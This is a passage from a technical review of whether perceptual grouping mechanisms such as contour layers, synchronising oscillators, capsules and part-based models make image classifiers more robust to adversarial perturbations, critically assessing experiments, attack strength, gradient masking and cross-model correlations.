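| Detector | Change per input that hides the object | Change per input that creates one from a blank image | Total change that hides the object, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed threefold gain | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.0 |
| Gain that switches off below 0.4 | just over 0.1 | 0.3 | just over 0.1 |
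| Contour total, no gain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Contour total, gain of 1 + S | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In the example, the score depends on a contour that a person could also see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to doubt that real classifiers work this way. They define a feature $f$ as any number computed from the image. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if

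$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

meaning that on average it points to the correct label. It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose a faint pattern has a strength of +0.01 in every photograph of a dog and −0.01 in every photograph of a cat. It predicts the label perfectly, but a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, can reverse it. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, so it does not penalize the network for using such a pattern.

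To test whether real images contain useful patterns like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then used that class as its label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

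| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a dog's shape predicts the wrong label, and a network that learned from shape would do worse than guessing. The new network must have learned from the perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

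One view is that grouping doesn't affect adversarial vulnerability. Classifiers rely on patterns that predict labels but that people don't use, and attackers change those patterns. Reorganising the visible parts of an image leaves the patterns in place, so the attack still works.

### Whether these patterns would survive grouping

It is open to dispute how far the patterns come from the images and how far from the training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images that kept only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. Other networks trained with labels learned well from these images, but networks trained without labels learned much less. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31% of what the same kind of training achieved with normal images, compared with 79% for robust features. Perturbations also transferred well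 between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training.

A network trained in a way that favours grouping, such as masked-image training, may rely on different patterns, but these aren't necessarily safer. Li, Wang and colleagues found at most trivial robustness under AutoAttack at 4/255 in any of the networks trained without labels.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some perturbations don't use predictive patterns. To identify these perturbations, Crawford and colleagues checked whether each one also changed the outputs of four copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. If those outputs barely changed, they called the perturbation an *adversarial bug*, a weakness of one set of weights. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks on a standard ResNet-50 at 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255.

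Bugs are fragile. When researchers deliberately made perturbations that didn't transfer, random cropping, rotation and similar alterations restored the correct label in about 86% of cases. Combining evidence from many parts might also remove bugs, which would help against weak attacks but hardly at all against perturbations of size 8/255.

It is also uncertain whether reorganising the parts would affect the predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are entangled with robust features. For example, a network might recognise an ear partly from a faint fringe along its edge. Changing how the network links edges could then change how much it relies on the fringe.

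Still, such patterns are hard to remove. Ilyas and colleagues made training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the new network's robust accuracy was 42.2% for perturbations of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. They conclude that the new network had still found non-robust features in the images. A network that receives grouped parts could also find non-robust features in them.

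### A limit that applies to people too

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit that no grouping mechanism can escape. The theorem covers all possible images of $n$ by $n$ pixels, with $h$ colour values per pixel and a finite number of brightness levels. Take any classifier and any class that contains at most half of these images. For any $c > 0$, the share of the class that keeps its label under every change to at most

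$$2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$$

colour values is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$. With $n = 224$, $h = 3$ and $c = 1.5$, an attacker can move about 98% of the class to another label by changing at most 584 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4% of them.

The proof treats each image as a point and links two points if the images differ in one value. Because each image has so many values, nearly all the points in a set containing at most half of them are close to the set's edge.

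The theorem has little bearing on ordinary attacks. Nearly all possible images look like static, so the 98% of a class that could be lost this way might not include a single photograph. The changes can also take a pixel value from black to full brightness. The bound is trivial for attacks that limit the largest change, such as those at 8/255, because it only guarantees success with changes as large as the full range.

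The theorem also cannot explain why people resist perturbations that fool networks, since it applies to human classification too. Dai and Gifford give the example of line drawings, where a few thin lines can add a parachute to a photograph and people immediately see it.

### What a grouping mechanism has to do

Grouping lowers adversarial vulnerability only if it moves the decision boundary further from the images the classifier should get right. A stronger response to the contour isn't enough, as the detector with a gain of $1 + S$ shows. In the ten-input example, the boundary moved when the background's relative weight fell. In a photograph, grouping would also have to separate the object's outline from smooth scratches and shadows.

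The grouping itself must be hard to disrupt. *On sparse connectivity, adversarial robustness, and a novel model* (2020) proposes that a contour detector's response should keep falling as parts of the contour fade. How fast it falls matters just as much. Suppose the gain is 1 plus four times the weakest contour input. It is then still threefold for the clean image but shrinks gradually as that input weakens. With a threshold of 2.11, the attacker must change each input by 0.167 to hide the object or to create one. This matches the full benefit of the fixed gain, even though the gain now depends on inputs that the attacker controls. Hiding the object by changing a single input takes a change of about 0.42, compared with just over 0.1 with the switch.

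The label also has to depend on the grouped parts, with no easy way to predict it from other features. Adding one faint pattern, with a strength of 0.01 and a weight of 300, to the detector with the fixed threefold gain raises the clean total from 6 to 9. A network might learn such a pattern if the pattern predicts the label well. If the threshold is again half the clean total, the change needed to hide the object falls from 0.167 to 0.014, less than half of 8/255, even though the contour still has its full gain.

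## Attack experiments that vary grouping

The size of the gain was known in the examples with ten inputs, but to measure it in a real network, researchers have to add a grouping mechanism, train the network with it and attack the result. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2021), in *Bio-inspired Robustness*, set two conditions for experiments that borrow a mechanism from biology. Researchers should compare the network with and without the working mechanism, and show that the mechanism helps for the reason they gave. Most of the experiments below meet the first condition at least partly, but few meet the second.

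### A contour layer in AlexNet

Khan and colleagues tested their argument about smooth contours in 2018 by adding one layer to AlexNet. It takes the output $A_F$ of the first convolutional layer and computes

$$A_L(x,y,k) = A_F(x,y,k) + \sigma\Big(A_F(x,y,k)\sum_{m,n,i} W_k(m,n,i)\,A_F(x-m,\,y-n,\,i) + b_k\Big)$$

for filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The first term passes the original response on. The second adds the same response multiplied by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses. $W_k$ holds the weights for a neighbourhood of 35 by 35 positions, $b_k$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function.

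Khan and colleagues trained the contour layer separately, on displays in which some Gabor elements formed a path. The training target was a particular gain for each path. The gain for straight paths came from recordings of monkey neurons, and the researchers reduced it for curved paths in line with how much worse people detect those. They then froze the first convolutional layer and the contour layer and retrained the rest of AlexNet on ImageNet.

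As intended, the layer's gain rose with the number of aligned elements and fell as the path bent more or the elements moved farther apart. The layer also strengthened responses to circles, which it had not been trained on. But it had contour weights for only 22 of the 96 filters. The others either did not detect edges or responded to stripes too fine for the displays, so the layer left their output unchanged.

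Khan and colleagues limited how many pixels the attack could change, but not how much it could change each one. A search program started from random choices of pixels and colours and improved them using only the network's output probabilities. In each of three trials, the researchers attacked 300 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Changed pixels | Attack success, AlexNet | Attack success, with contour layer |
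|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 ± 0.4% | 8.2 ± 1.8% |
| 3 | 10.6 ± 2.2% | 9.8 ± 2.0% |
| 5 | 10.4 ± 2.1% | 9.6 ± 1.8% |

The contour layer did better in every row, but only by one to three photographs out of 300, well within the spread between trials. Khan and colleagues call the results preliminary but still conclude that contour integration offers some protection, and differences this small don't support even that limited claim.

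The attack was also weak. Its success rate against plain AlexNet fell slightly when the limit rose from three pixels to five, even though the higher limit still allows every three-pixel change. The search was evidently missing perturbations that would have worked. The researchers who devised the attack had reported 41% success against AlexNet with a single pixel. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to image preprocessing and shorter training, and say that the search needs tuning.

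In 2023, Khan, Wong and Tripp returned to the subject in *Modeling the Role of Contour Integration in Visual Inference*, with a recurrent model and a better control. On contours hidden among random edges, the model behaved much like the brain. On natural images, it strengthened weak contours and could identify whether two points lay on the same contour. But a network with the same number of adjustable weights and no recurrence did as well or better on natural images. These tasks measure contour perception, not robustness, but the control's performance shows why the 2018 comparison needed a control with an equally large extra layer, such as one with the same weights in scrambled positions. Without such a control, even a clear benefit could have come from the additional weights.

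### Surround modulation and the problem of noise

In the primary visual cortex, the image outside a neuron's receptive field can weaken its response as well as strengthen it. Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs*, built a first stage with this property. Gabor filters detect edges, the network adds random noise to their responses, and a further step then divides each response by a signal from its surroundings. In general, such a division has the form

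$$r = \frac{c}{k + s},$$

where $c$ is the filter's own response, $s$ is the activity around it and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 1$, an isolated edge with a response of 1 keeps that response, while one with a surround signal of 1 drops to 0.5.

This probably does not count as grouping, because the surround weights are the same in every direction. A neighbour that continues an edge counts as much as one beside it, whereas an association field depends on the difference between them. This kind of division could even weaken an edge because it belongs to a long contour, the opposite of what Khan and colleagues' layer does.

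Mohammed and colleagues compared the network with AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VOneNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, using PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the label. They report that the network was the most robust under PGD on both datasets and under the stronger Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet100. However, they give rankings without accuracy figures, do not test the network without its noise, and do not say whether the attacks averaged over the noise.

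The omission matters because of the results for VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. The network's first stage has fixed Gabor filters, units modelled on two types of cortical cell, and noise, but no surround modulation. Dapello and colleagues attacked it with PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step to keep the noise from disrupting the attack. Its accuracy averaged 51.1% across several kinds and sizes of attack, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

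They then removed one component at a time and retrained the network. Without the noise, accuracy fell by 30.6 points, to about 20.5%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the noise, but adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement, a measure that also includes accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions.

When Dapello and colleagues trained VOneNet with noise but switched it off during the attack, more than half of the gain in robustness remained, so training with noise had made the later layers more robust. The rest of the gain came from noise during the attack.

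The average of 51.1% also hides how quickly the benefit disappears. It was close to the 52.3% of an adversarially trained network, but Machiraju and colleagues separated the results by size. VOneNet was 1.1 points better at 1/1020, a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file. At 1/255 it was 25 points worse, and at 4/255 about 34 points worse. Liu, Ts’o and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER-AiD*, attacked VOneNet's first stage on a smaller classifier with Auto-PGD, the form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. It kept 9.0% accuracy at 1/255 and none at 2/255. (Networks with this kind of first stage are also the ones that Hoak and colleagues had to drop from their comparison.)

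Gabor filters and noise can give a network a good deal of measured robustness without any grouping. Mohammed and colleagues' comparison with VOneNet partly controls for this, since both networks have those components. But in their network the noise enters before the division, which makes the surround signal noisy too. This may make the network's gradient harder for an attacker to use than VOneNet's, even if the surround adds no real robustness. To separate real robustness from this effect, researchers would have to train four networks (with both the surround and the noise, with each alone, and with neither) and attack all of them with averaged gradients.

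### Units that synchronise

The oscillator networks of Miyato and colleagues are a better test, because these researchers also measured how well the networks group. The networks use a more general version of the phase model described earlier, in which oscillator $i$ is an arrow $\mathbf{x}_i$ of length 1 in $N$ dimensions. At each step,

$$\Delta\mathbf{x}_i = \Omega_i\mathbf{x}_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_i}\Big(\mathbf{c}_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\mathbf{x}_j\Big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i \leftarrow \frac{\mathbf{x}_i + \gamma\,\Delta\mathbf{x}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}_i + \gamma\,\Delta\mathbf{x}_i\|}.$$

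$\Omega_i$ makes the arrow rotate by itself, $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the input from the image or the previous layer, and $J_{ij}$ holds the learned links to other oscillators. The input and the links together push the arrow, and the projection, $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{y} - (\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}$, keeps only the part of this push perpendicular to the arrow. $\gamma$ sets the step size, and the division restores the arrow's length to 1.

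Suitable links make arrows turn towards each other, so the units that respond to one object can end up pointing one way and those that respond to another object a different way. The next layer uses the length of weighted sums of arrows. Two arrows of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they agree, 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. The length therefore indicates whether the units have synchronised, whatever direction they share.

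Miyato and colleagues measured grouping by training networks without labels, clustering their final activations and comparing the clusters with the true outlines of the objects. Their score is 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. On CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects, a two-layer oscillator network scored 80.5. A network that repeated ordinary self-attention in the same way scored 76.3, so oscillators aren't necessary for much of the grouping. On PascalVOC photographs, the average overlap between clusters and objects was 52.0% for the oscillators, 47.2% for DINO and 34.0% for a masked autoencoder.

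The attack experiments used other oscillator networks, trained to classify CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a convolutional version kept 58.9% accuracy and one with self-attention in its last block kept 51.6%. An ordinary ResNet-18 and a vision transformer both fell to 0%.

These attacks had to average their gradients because the oscillators start in random directions, so the same image gives a slightly different output each time. A step that raises the loss from one starting state may lower it from another. The attacker therefore uses

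$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(x; z_k),\, y\big),$$

where $z_k$ is the starting state in run $k$. Averaging 20 independent runs shrinks the random part of the gradient to $1/\sqrt{20}$ of its size, or about 22%. Without this step, the attack could fail just because it was following the noise.

The experiments on oscillator networks have unusually good controls. A network that repeated ordinary convolutions in place of the oscillator updates had 0% robust accuracy, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the result. Training on noisy images doesn't explain it either, since a ResNet trained that way reached only 25.5% robust accuracy, compared with 64.9% for an oscillator network of similar accuracy on clean images. Habibi and colleagues, who added predictive pretraining to these networks, found that a version without random starting states had 76.8% robust accuracy, about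 the same as their random version.

### Good grouping without robustness

That leaves grouping as a possible cause. If it were responsible, it should have collapsed along with robustness in the four-dimensional networks. Miyato and colleagues' own results show the opposite:

| Oscillator network | Grouping score on CLEVRTex | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 44.6 | 51.6% |
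| Four dimensions | 80.5 | 0.0% |
| With the projection | 80.5 | 64.9% |
| Without the projection | 79.0 | 0.1% |

Two separate design changes affect grouping and robustness differently. The first gives one version that groups well but has no robustness and another that is robust but groups poorly. The second, removing the projection, destroys the robustness but hardly changes the grouping.

The two columns come from different networks, trained on different images for different tasks, and nobody has measured both abilities in one network. Miyato and colleagues point out that the low grouping score for two dimensions also reflects a general failure to learn the task well. The four-dimensional result is more informative, and indicates that synchronising into object-like groups is not enough to produce the resistance to attack seen in the two-dimensional networks.

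Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators bind each other so tightly that no unit can follow the attacker's gradient independently, while four-dimensional ones leave enough freedom for the perturbation to get through. The update rule suggests another explanation, gradient masking, which would mean the model is less robust than it appears. If a two-dimensional arrow points along the first axis, the step size is 1 and the sideways push is 10, the arrow turns by arctan(10), or 84.3°, ignoring its own rotation. A push of 11 turns it by 84.8°, and a push of −10 turns it by 84.3° the other way. With pushes this strong, the update depends mostly on the push's sign and very little on its size, so the gradient nearly vanishes except around the point where the sign changes. Rounding a network's inputs hides its gradient in much the same way.

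The same reasoning predicts both collapses in the table. In four dimensions, a strong push still turns the arrow by nearly 90°, but there are three sideways directions, and the arrow's heading among them varies smoothly with the push. Without the projection, the new direction also varies smoothly, so the attack would get a usable gradient in both cases.

Whether trained networks receive pushes this strong is unknown. Miyato and colleagues report that two-dimensional oscillators fluctuate noticeably from one step to the next, as this explanation would predict. But they also found that perturbations limited to 64/255 changed pictures in ways that people could interpret, which would be odd if the gradients were useless.

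Habibi and colleagues' tests for gradient masking also gave mixed results. Reassuringly, accuracy under PGD fell slowly, from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did less damage than the gradient attacks. But perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to their network cut its accuracy to 70.6%, below the 76.6% under averaged AutoAttack. Machiraju and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to a network should do better than one who has never seen it. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the 76.6% further. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks would already bring the figure to 70.6% or less.

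There are two further reasons for caution. The version of AutoAttack for random networks contains only the two forms of PGD, so it lacks the check that Square Attack normally provides. An appendix also reports robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1% for two training runs with identical listed settings, although the main result varied by less than one percentage point over five runs.

A simple next step would be to run the full AutoAttack on the version without random starting states, where it can be applied. A more demanding attack would compute gradients with the projection removed, or with a smaller step size, and then apply the perturbation to the original network. If accuracy fell close to 0, the oscillators would have been masking the gradient. If it stayed high, the robustness would be real, but the four-dimensional networks would still be evidence against grouping as its cause.

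### Parts and capsules

Some classifiers have to find an object's parts before they label it. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes two such designs. In the networks Sitawarin and colleagues studied, one stage marks the parts of the object in the image, such as a head or a wheel, and a very small second stage predicts the label from them. The other design, ROCK, also marks the parts first but then uses a "judgement block" to choose the label. According to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), this block scores the parts separately and then uses rules that people wrote in advance to check how the parts are linked. It discounts implausible combinations, which may come from an attack.

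ROCK's developers reported much better robustness than conventional defences. But the judgement block contains a step with no gradient, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* warns that this may have inflated the result. PGD can't calculate how the pixels affect such a step, so it may miss perturbations that would get past the rules. A fair attack would replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or search using only the network's outputs. The tests of both designs also used small datasets, because few photographs come with labelled parts.

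Those part labels are a further difficulty. A network trained to locate an animal's head and legs receives much more information than one trained only to label it "dog", and the extra information may itself improve robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) supports this with theory and experiments. In the setting it analyses, single units mix several features of a class, and an attacker can fool the network by combining small changes to many features. Training with finer labels makes the classifier more robust. The paper interprets the success of part-based models in the same way.

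An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a second network to predict the same part labels as an extra task, without requiring it to use them for its answer. For ROCK, researchers could also keep the part scores and remove the rules about links, since only those rules concern how the parts relate to each other.

Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2017, have a form of grouping built into them, in which parts join a whole only if their arrangement fits. A capsule is a small group of units that represents a feature together with properties such as its position and orientation. Each capsule predicts what the capsules in the next layer should contain. A nose capsule, for example, might predict an upright face in a certain place. If $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{ij}$ is the prediction of capsule $i$ for capsule $j$, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is capsule $j$'s current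 output, the link between them becomes stronger when the product $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$ is large. Noses and mouths that predict the same face therefore reinforce each other, while a mouth in the wrong place loses influence.

Machiraju and colleagues describe how Yao Qin and colleagues used capsules to detect attacks. The capsule network reconstructs the image from the information for the predicted class. If an attacked 7 is classified as a 3, the reconstruction looks more like a 3 and differs from the input. The system flags an image when this difference exceeds a threshold. Qin and colleagues reported that it detected adversarial images made with PGD, their own variant of PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and other attacks.

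An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool the classifier and keep the reconstruction close to the input as well:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\,\big\|(x+\delta) - \rho(x+\delta)\big\|,$$

where $\rho$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts. This is harder, and a change large enough to satisfy both aims may make the picture look like a 3 to people too. In that case the network's answer is no longer clearly a mistake.

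Even so, the experiment is weak evidence about grouping in classifiers. Detection can't be compared with robust accuracy, because flagging an image does not give it the right label. The experiment also used only small images of handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers. And the detector depends on reconstruction, which researchers could add to an ordinary convolutional network. If that network detected attacks equally well, the agreement between capsules would not be the reason the detector works.

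### Filling in and edge maps

Liu and colleagues tried a defence based on the way people fill in missing parts of a scene. Their system divides an image into 16 squares. In each "glimpse", it keeps one square at full resolution and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. A network then reconstructs the whole image from several glimpses, and an ordinary classifier labels the reconstruction. With three glimpses in different squares, the system uses only about a third of the pixels, which removes the perturbation on the other two-thirds. The reconstruction replaces those missing pixels with values that are likely given the pixels it kept.

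A trained controller normally selects which parts of the image the model processes. An attacker can't compute a gradient through that selection, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version that always processes the same five squares.

| Classifier and defence | Accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, fixed glimpses | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
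| ResNet-50 | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| ResNet-50, fixed glimpses | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |

The full system did a few points better still, but as Liu and colleagues say, the comparison is unfair because the attack skipped the controller. The fixed version's advantage over adversarial training would be striking if it holds up. Oddly, although both classifiers fail almost completely at 4/255 without the defence, the same reconstruction leaves one at 6.2% and the other at 36.5%. Because the pixels are chosen at random, the attack also needs averaged gradients, and Liu and colleagues' 25 steps are few for a system with so many stages.

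They also used an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. At a perturbation size of 16/255, average accuracy was 32.7% for undefended classifiers and 47.9% for defended ones. White-box attacks reduce undefended classifiers' accuracy to almost zero at a quarter of that size, so this attack was too weak to show much about the defence.

Discarding pixels already removes most of the perturbation, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from filling in the gaps. A useful control would fill them with a simple average of nearby pixels. If the trained reconstruction did much better than this average under a strong attack, part of the benefit would have to come from what it learned about how scenes continue. The choice of glimpse locations seems to matter less. Glimpses at random locations produced gains of 6.4 to 17.8 points against perturbations transferred from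 other networks, and learned locations added only 3 to 5 more.

Borji (2021), in *Shape Defense*, bases two further defences on the observation that moderate perturbations leave the edges in an image mostly unchanged. In one, the classifier receives the colour values and an edge map, which is recomputed for every new image. In the other, a generative network turns the edge map into a clean-looking picture, which the classifier labels. Borji reports that both work against a range of attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and some designed for these defences, on more than ten datasets.

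Neither method isolates grouping. The first uses adversarial training, which makes networks more robust with or without edges. An edge map also records only where brightness changes sharply, without linking edges into contours. Many programs that draw edge maps use a threshold, which can also hide the gradient from an attack. The second method probably involves something like grouping, since the generative network has to turn separate edges into surfaces and objects. To test this, one could break up the edges while keeping their number and contrast the same, then measure how much the method's accuracy under attack falls.

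### Which comparisons isolate grouping

The experiments differ in what they hold constant:

| Experiment | Measured grouping? | Controls for noise? | Controls for extra processing? | Same supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contour layer | yes | no noise used | no | no, extra contour displays |
| Surround modulation | no | only through VOneNet | no | yes |
| Oscillators | yes, in separate networks | yes | yes | yes |
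| Part-based classifiers | parts only | not the main concern | no | no, part labels |
| Fixed-glimpse filling in | no | no | no | yes for the classifier |

The oscillator studies have by far the best controls, and in them good grouping and robustness do not go together. Khan and colleagues' study has the clearest grouping mechanism, but its attack was too weak and its differences too small to support any conclusion.

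All these studies change the network, which inevitably changes other things too. The alternative is to keep the network fixed and change the grouping cues in the image. Researchers could take photographs that a classifier labels correctly and add the same short line segments outside each object, either continuing its outline or turned away from it. They would then measure the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a limit on the largest change to any value, this is approximately

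$$\epsilon^{*} \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1},$$

where $m(x)$ is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label, and the bottom line adds up the absolute effects of all the colour values on that difference.

As with the detector whose gain was $1 + S$, doubling both the margin $m$ and its sensitivity to the pixels would leave $\epsilon^{*}$ unchanged. The experiment would therefore have to report both quantities and confirm $\epsilon^{*}$ with a real attack. It would also need a network that has been shown to group by good continuation, such as the AlexNet that Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned on contours, with its ImageNet-only version for comparison. If grouping protects the label, the aligned segments should raise $\epsilon^{*}$ more in the fine-tuned network than in the ImageNet-only one, but they should lower it if grouping mainly gives the attacker more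 influence over the label through context.

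## Robustness and human-likeness compared across models

Researchers can test whether more human-like networks are harder to fool by scoring how closely many existing networks resemble human vision and then attacking them all. This covers far more designs than building a new network for each test would, but the networks differ in training data, size and architecture, which makes any correlation hard to interpret.

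### 118 networks under AutoAttack

Hoak and colleagues took their networks from Brain-Score, the benchmark collection that Biscione and Bowers also used. It listed scores for 434 networks, of which 197 were available. The researchers removed 72 that would not load or did not suit ImageNet, then the seven V1-like networks on which AutoAttack would not run, leaving 118. Earlier work had reported that those seven were both more brain-like and more robust, so keeping them might have strengthened the correlation, but possibly only because masked gradients made them look more robust.

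The 106 benchmarks fall into three types. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the primate visual cortex, and behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure performance, for example on distorted images, whether or not the network performs like people. Hoak and colleagues averaged each network's scores within each type and compared the averages with its robust accuracy at three attack sizes.

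| Average score | Most variance in robust accuracy explained | Attack sizes with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Explaining 13% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so a network's average match with the brain is only a weak predictor of its robustness. Performance predicted robustness better than either kind of human-likeness, except at the largest attack size.

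Results differed greatly between benchmarks, which the averages do not show. At 0.5/255 and 1/255, scores on many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy, so networks with more human-like answers tended to be easier to fool. One possible reason is that the sample includes many large networks pretrained on captioned web images. Such training may make a network's answers more human-like, but it does not teach the network to resist attacks.

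The six benchmarks with the strongest positive correlations all involve texture, and Hoak and colleagues describe them as measuring selectivity towards texture, but a high score doesn't mean that a network classifies objects by texture. Some of the benchmarks measure how well a network's activations predict the responses of areas V1 and V2 to images of natural textures. Others use images whose shape and texture conflict, and give a higher score for choosing the *shape*. Networks that relied more on shape therefore tended to be more robust. This fits an earlier report by Dapello and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex*, that networks better at explaining V1 responses were harder to fool with very small perturbations.

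Comparing 106 benchmarks at three attack sizes gives 318 correlations, and the strongest of so many are likely to be somewhat overestimated. But chance alone probably doesn't explain why several related benchmarks had the strongest correlations.

None of the benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues single out measures grouping. A grouping test elsewhere in the collection would have had little effect on the averages, and the overall Brain-Score can't replace such a test, since Biscione and Bowers found no link between it and their grouping results. Lonnqvist and colleagues came closest to comparing grouping with adversarial robustness. They measured a form of contour integration in many networks, but related it to how the networks handled corrupted photographs, not attacks.

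### How a dozen networks can create a correlation

About a dozen of the 118 networks have names that indicate adversarial training. Since adversarial training raises both robust accuracy and shape bias, these few could produce a correlation that doesn't exist among the others.

Suppose a share $p$ of the networks is adversarially trained. On average, these networks exceed the rest by $\Delta_s$ in shape bias and $\Delta_a$ in robust accuracy. Within each group the two measures are unrelated, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$. Across all the networks, the correlation is still

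$$r = \frac{q\,\Delta_s\Delta_a}{\sqrt{(\sigma_s^2 + q\,\Delta_s^2)(\sigma_a^2 + q\,\Delta_a^2)}}, \qquad q = p(1-p).$$

In an invented but not extreme example, 12 of 118 networks differ from the rest by 0.3 in shape bias and 0.5 in robust accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.1 within each group. The correlation across all 118 is then $r = 0.56$, even though shape bias would not predict robustness among the other 106 networks.

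Hoak and colleagues don't report the correlations without these networks, though doing so would be an easy check. Their sample also includes five networks trained wholly or partly on stylised images, which raises shape bias without adversarial training. If shape bias itself protects a network, those five should be more robust than ordinary networks of the same design.

The same problem would affect a correlation between grouping and robustness, if someone found one. It would have three possible explanations:

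- Grouping protects the label. Weakening the grouping in a finished network should then lower its robust accuracy.
- Adversarial training makes networks robust and also makes them group, as a side effect. Grouping should then rise with the strength of the training, but weakening it afterwards should leave robustness unchanged.
- Something else produces both. Changing that factor should then change both, even in networks without adversarial training.

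### The width of the frequency channel

The range of spatial frequencies a network uses is one candidate for a common cause. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured this range in 14 people and 76 networks. They converted photographs to grey images at 20% of their original contrast and added random noise limited to one band of frequencies, with each band spanning one octave (a doubling of frequency). The people and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

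For each of seven bands, the researchers found how much noise it took to bring accuracy down to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the observer must rely on that band. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and called it the observer's *channel*. Its bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height,

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}\ \text{octaves},$$

where $\sigma$ is the curve's standard deviation. The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to almost 6. Noise at frequencies that people hardly use can therefore disrupt a network, and it seems natural to suppose that adversarial perturbations succeed for the same reason.

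The results for shape bias fit this idea. Networks with narrower channels were more shape-biased, and bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias. Adding the channel's centre frequency and its peak sensitivity to noise raised the figure to 51%.

The results for attacks don't fit, because bandwidth had no significant relation to accuracy under PGD across all 76 networks. But this is weak evidence, since the attack was so strong that most ordinary networks did badly, leaving little variation in accuracy to explain. It allowed changes of 0.1, which is about 25/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1, or 25 times the largest size Hoak and colleagues used.

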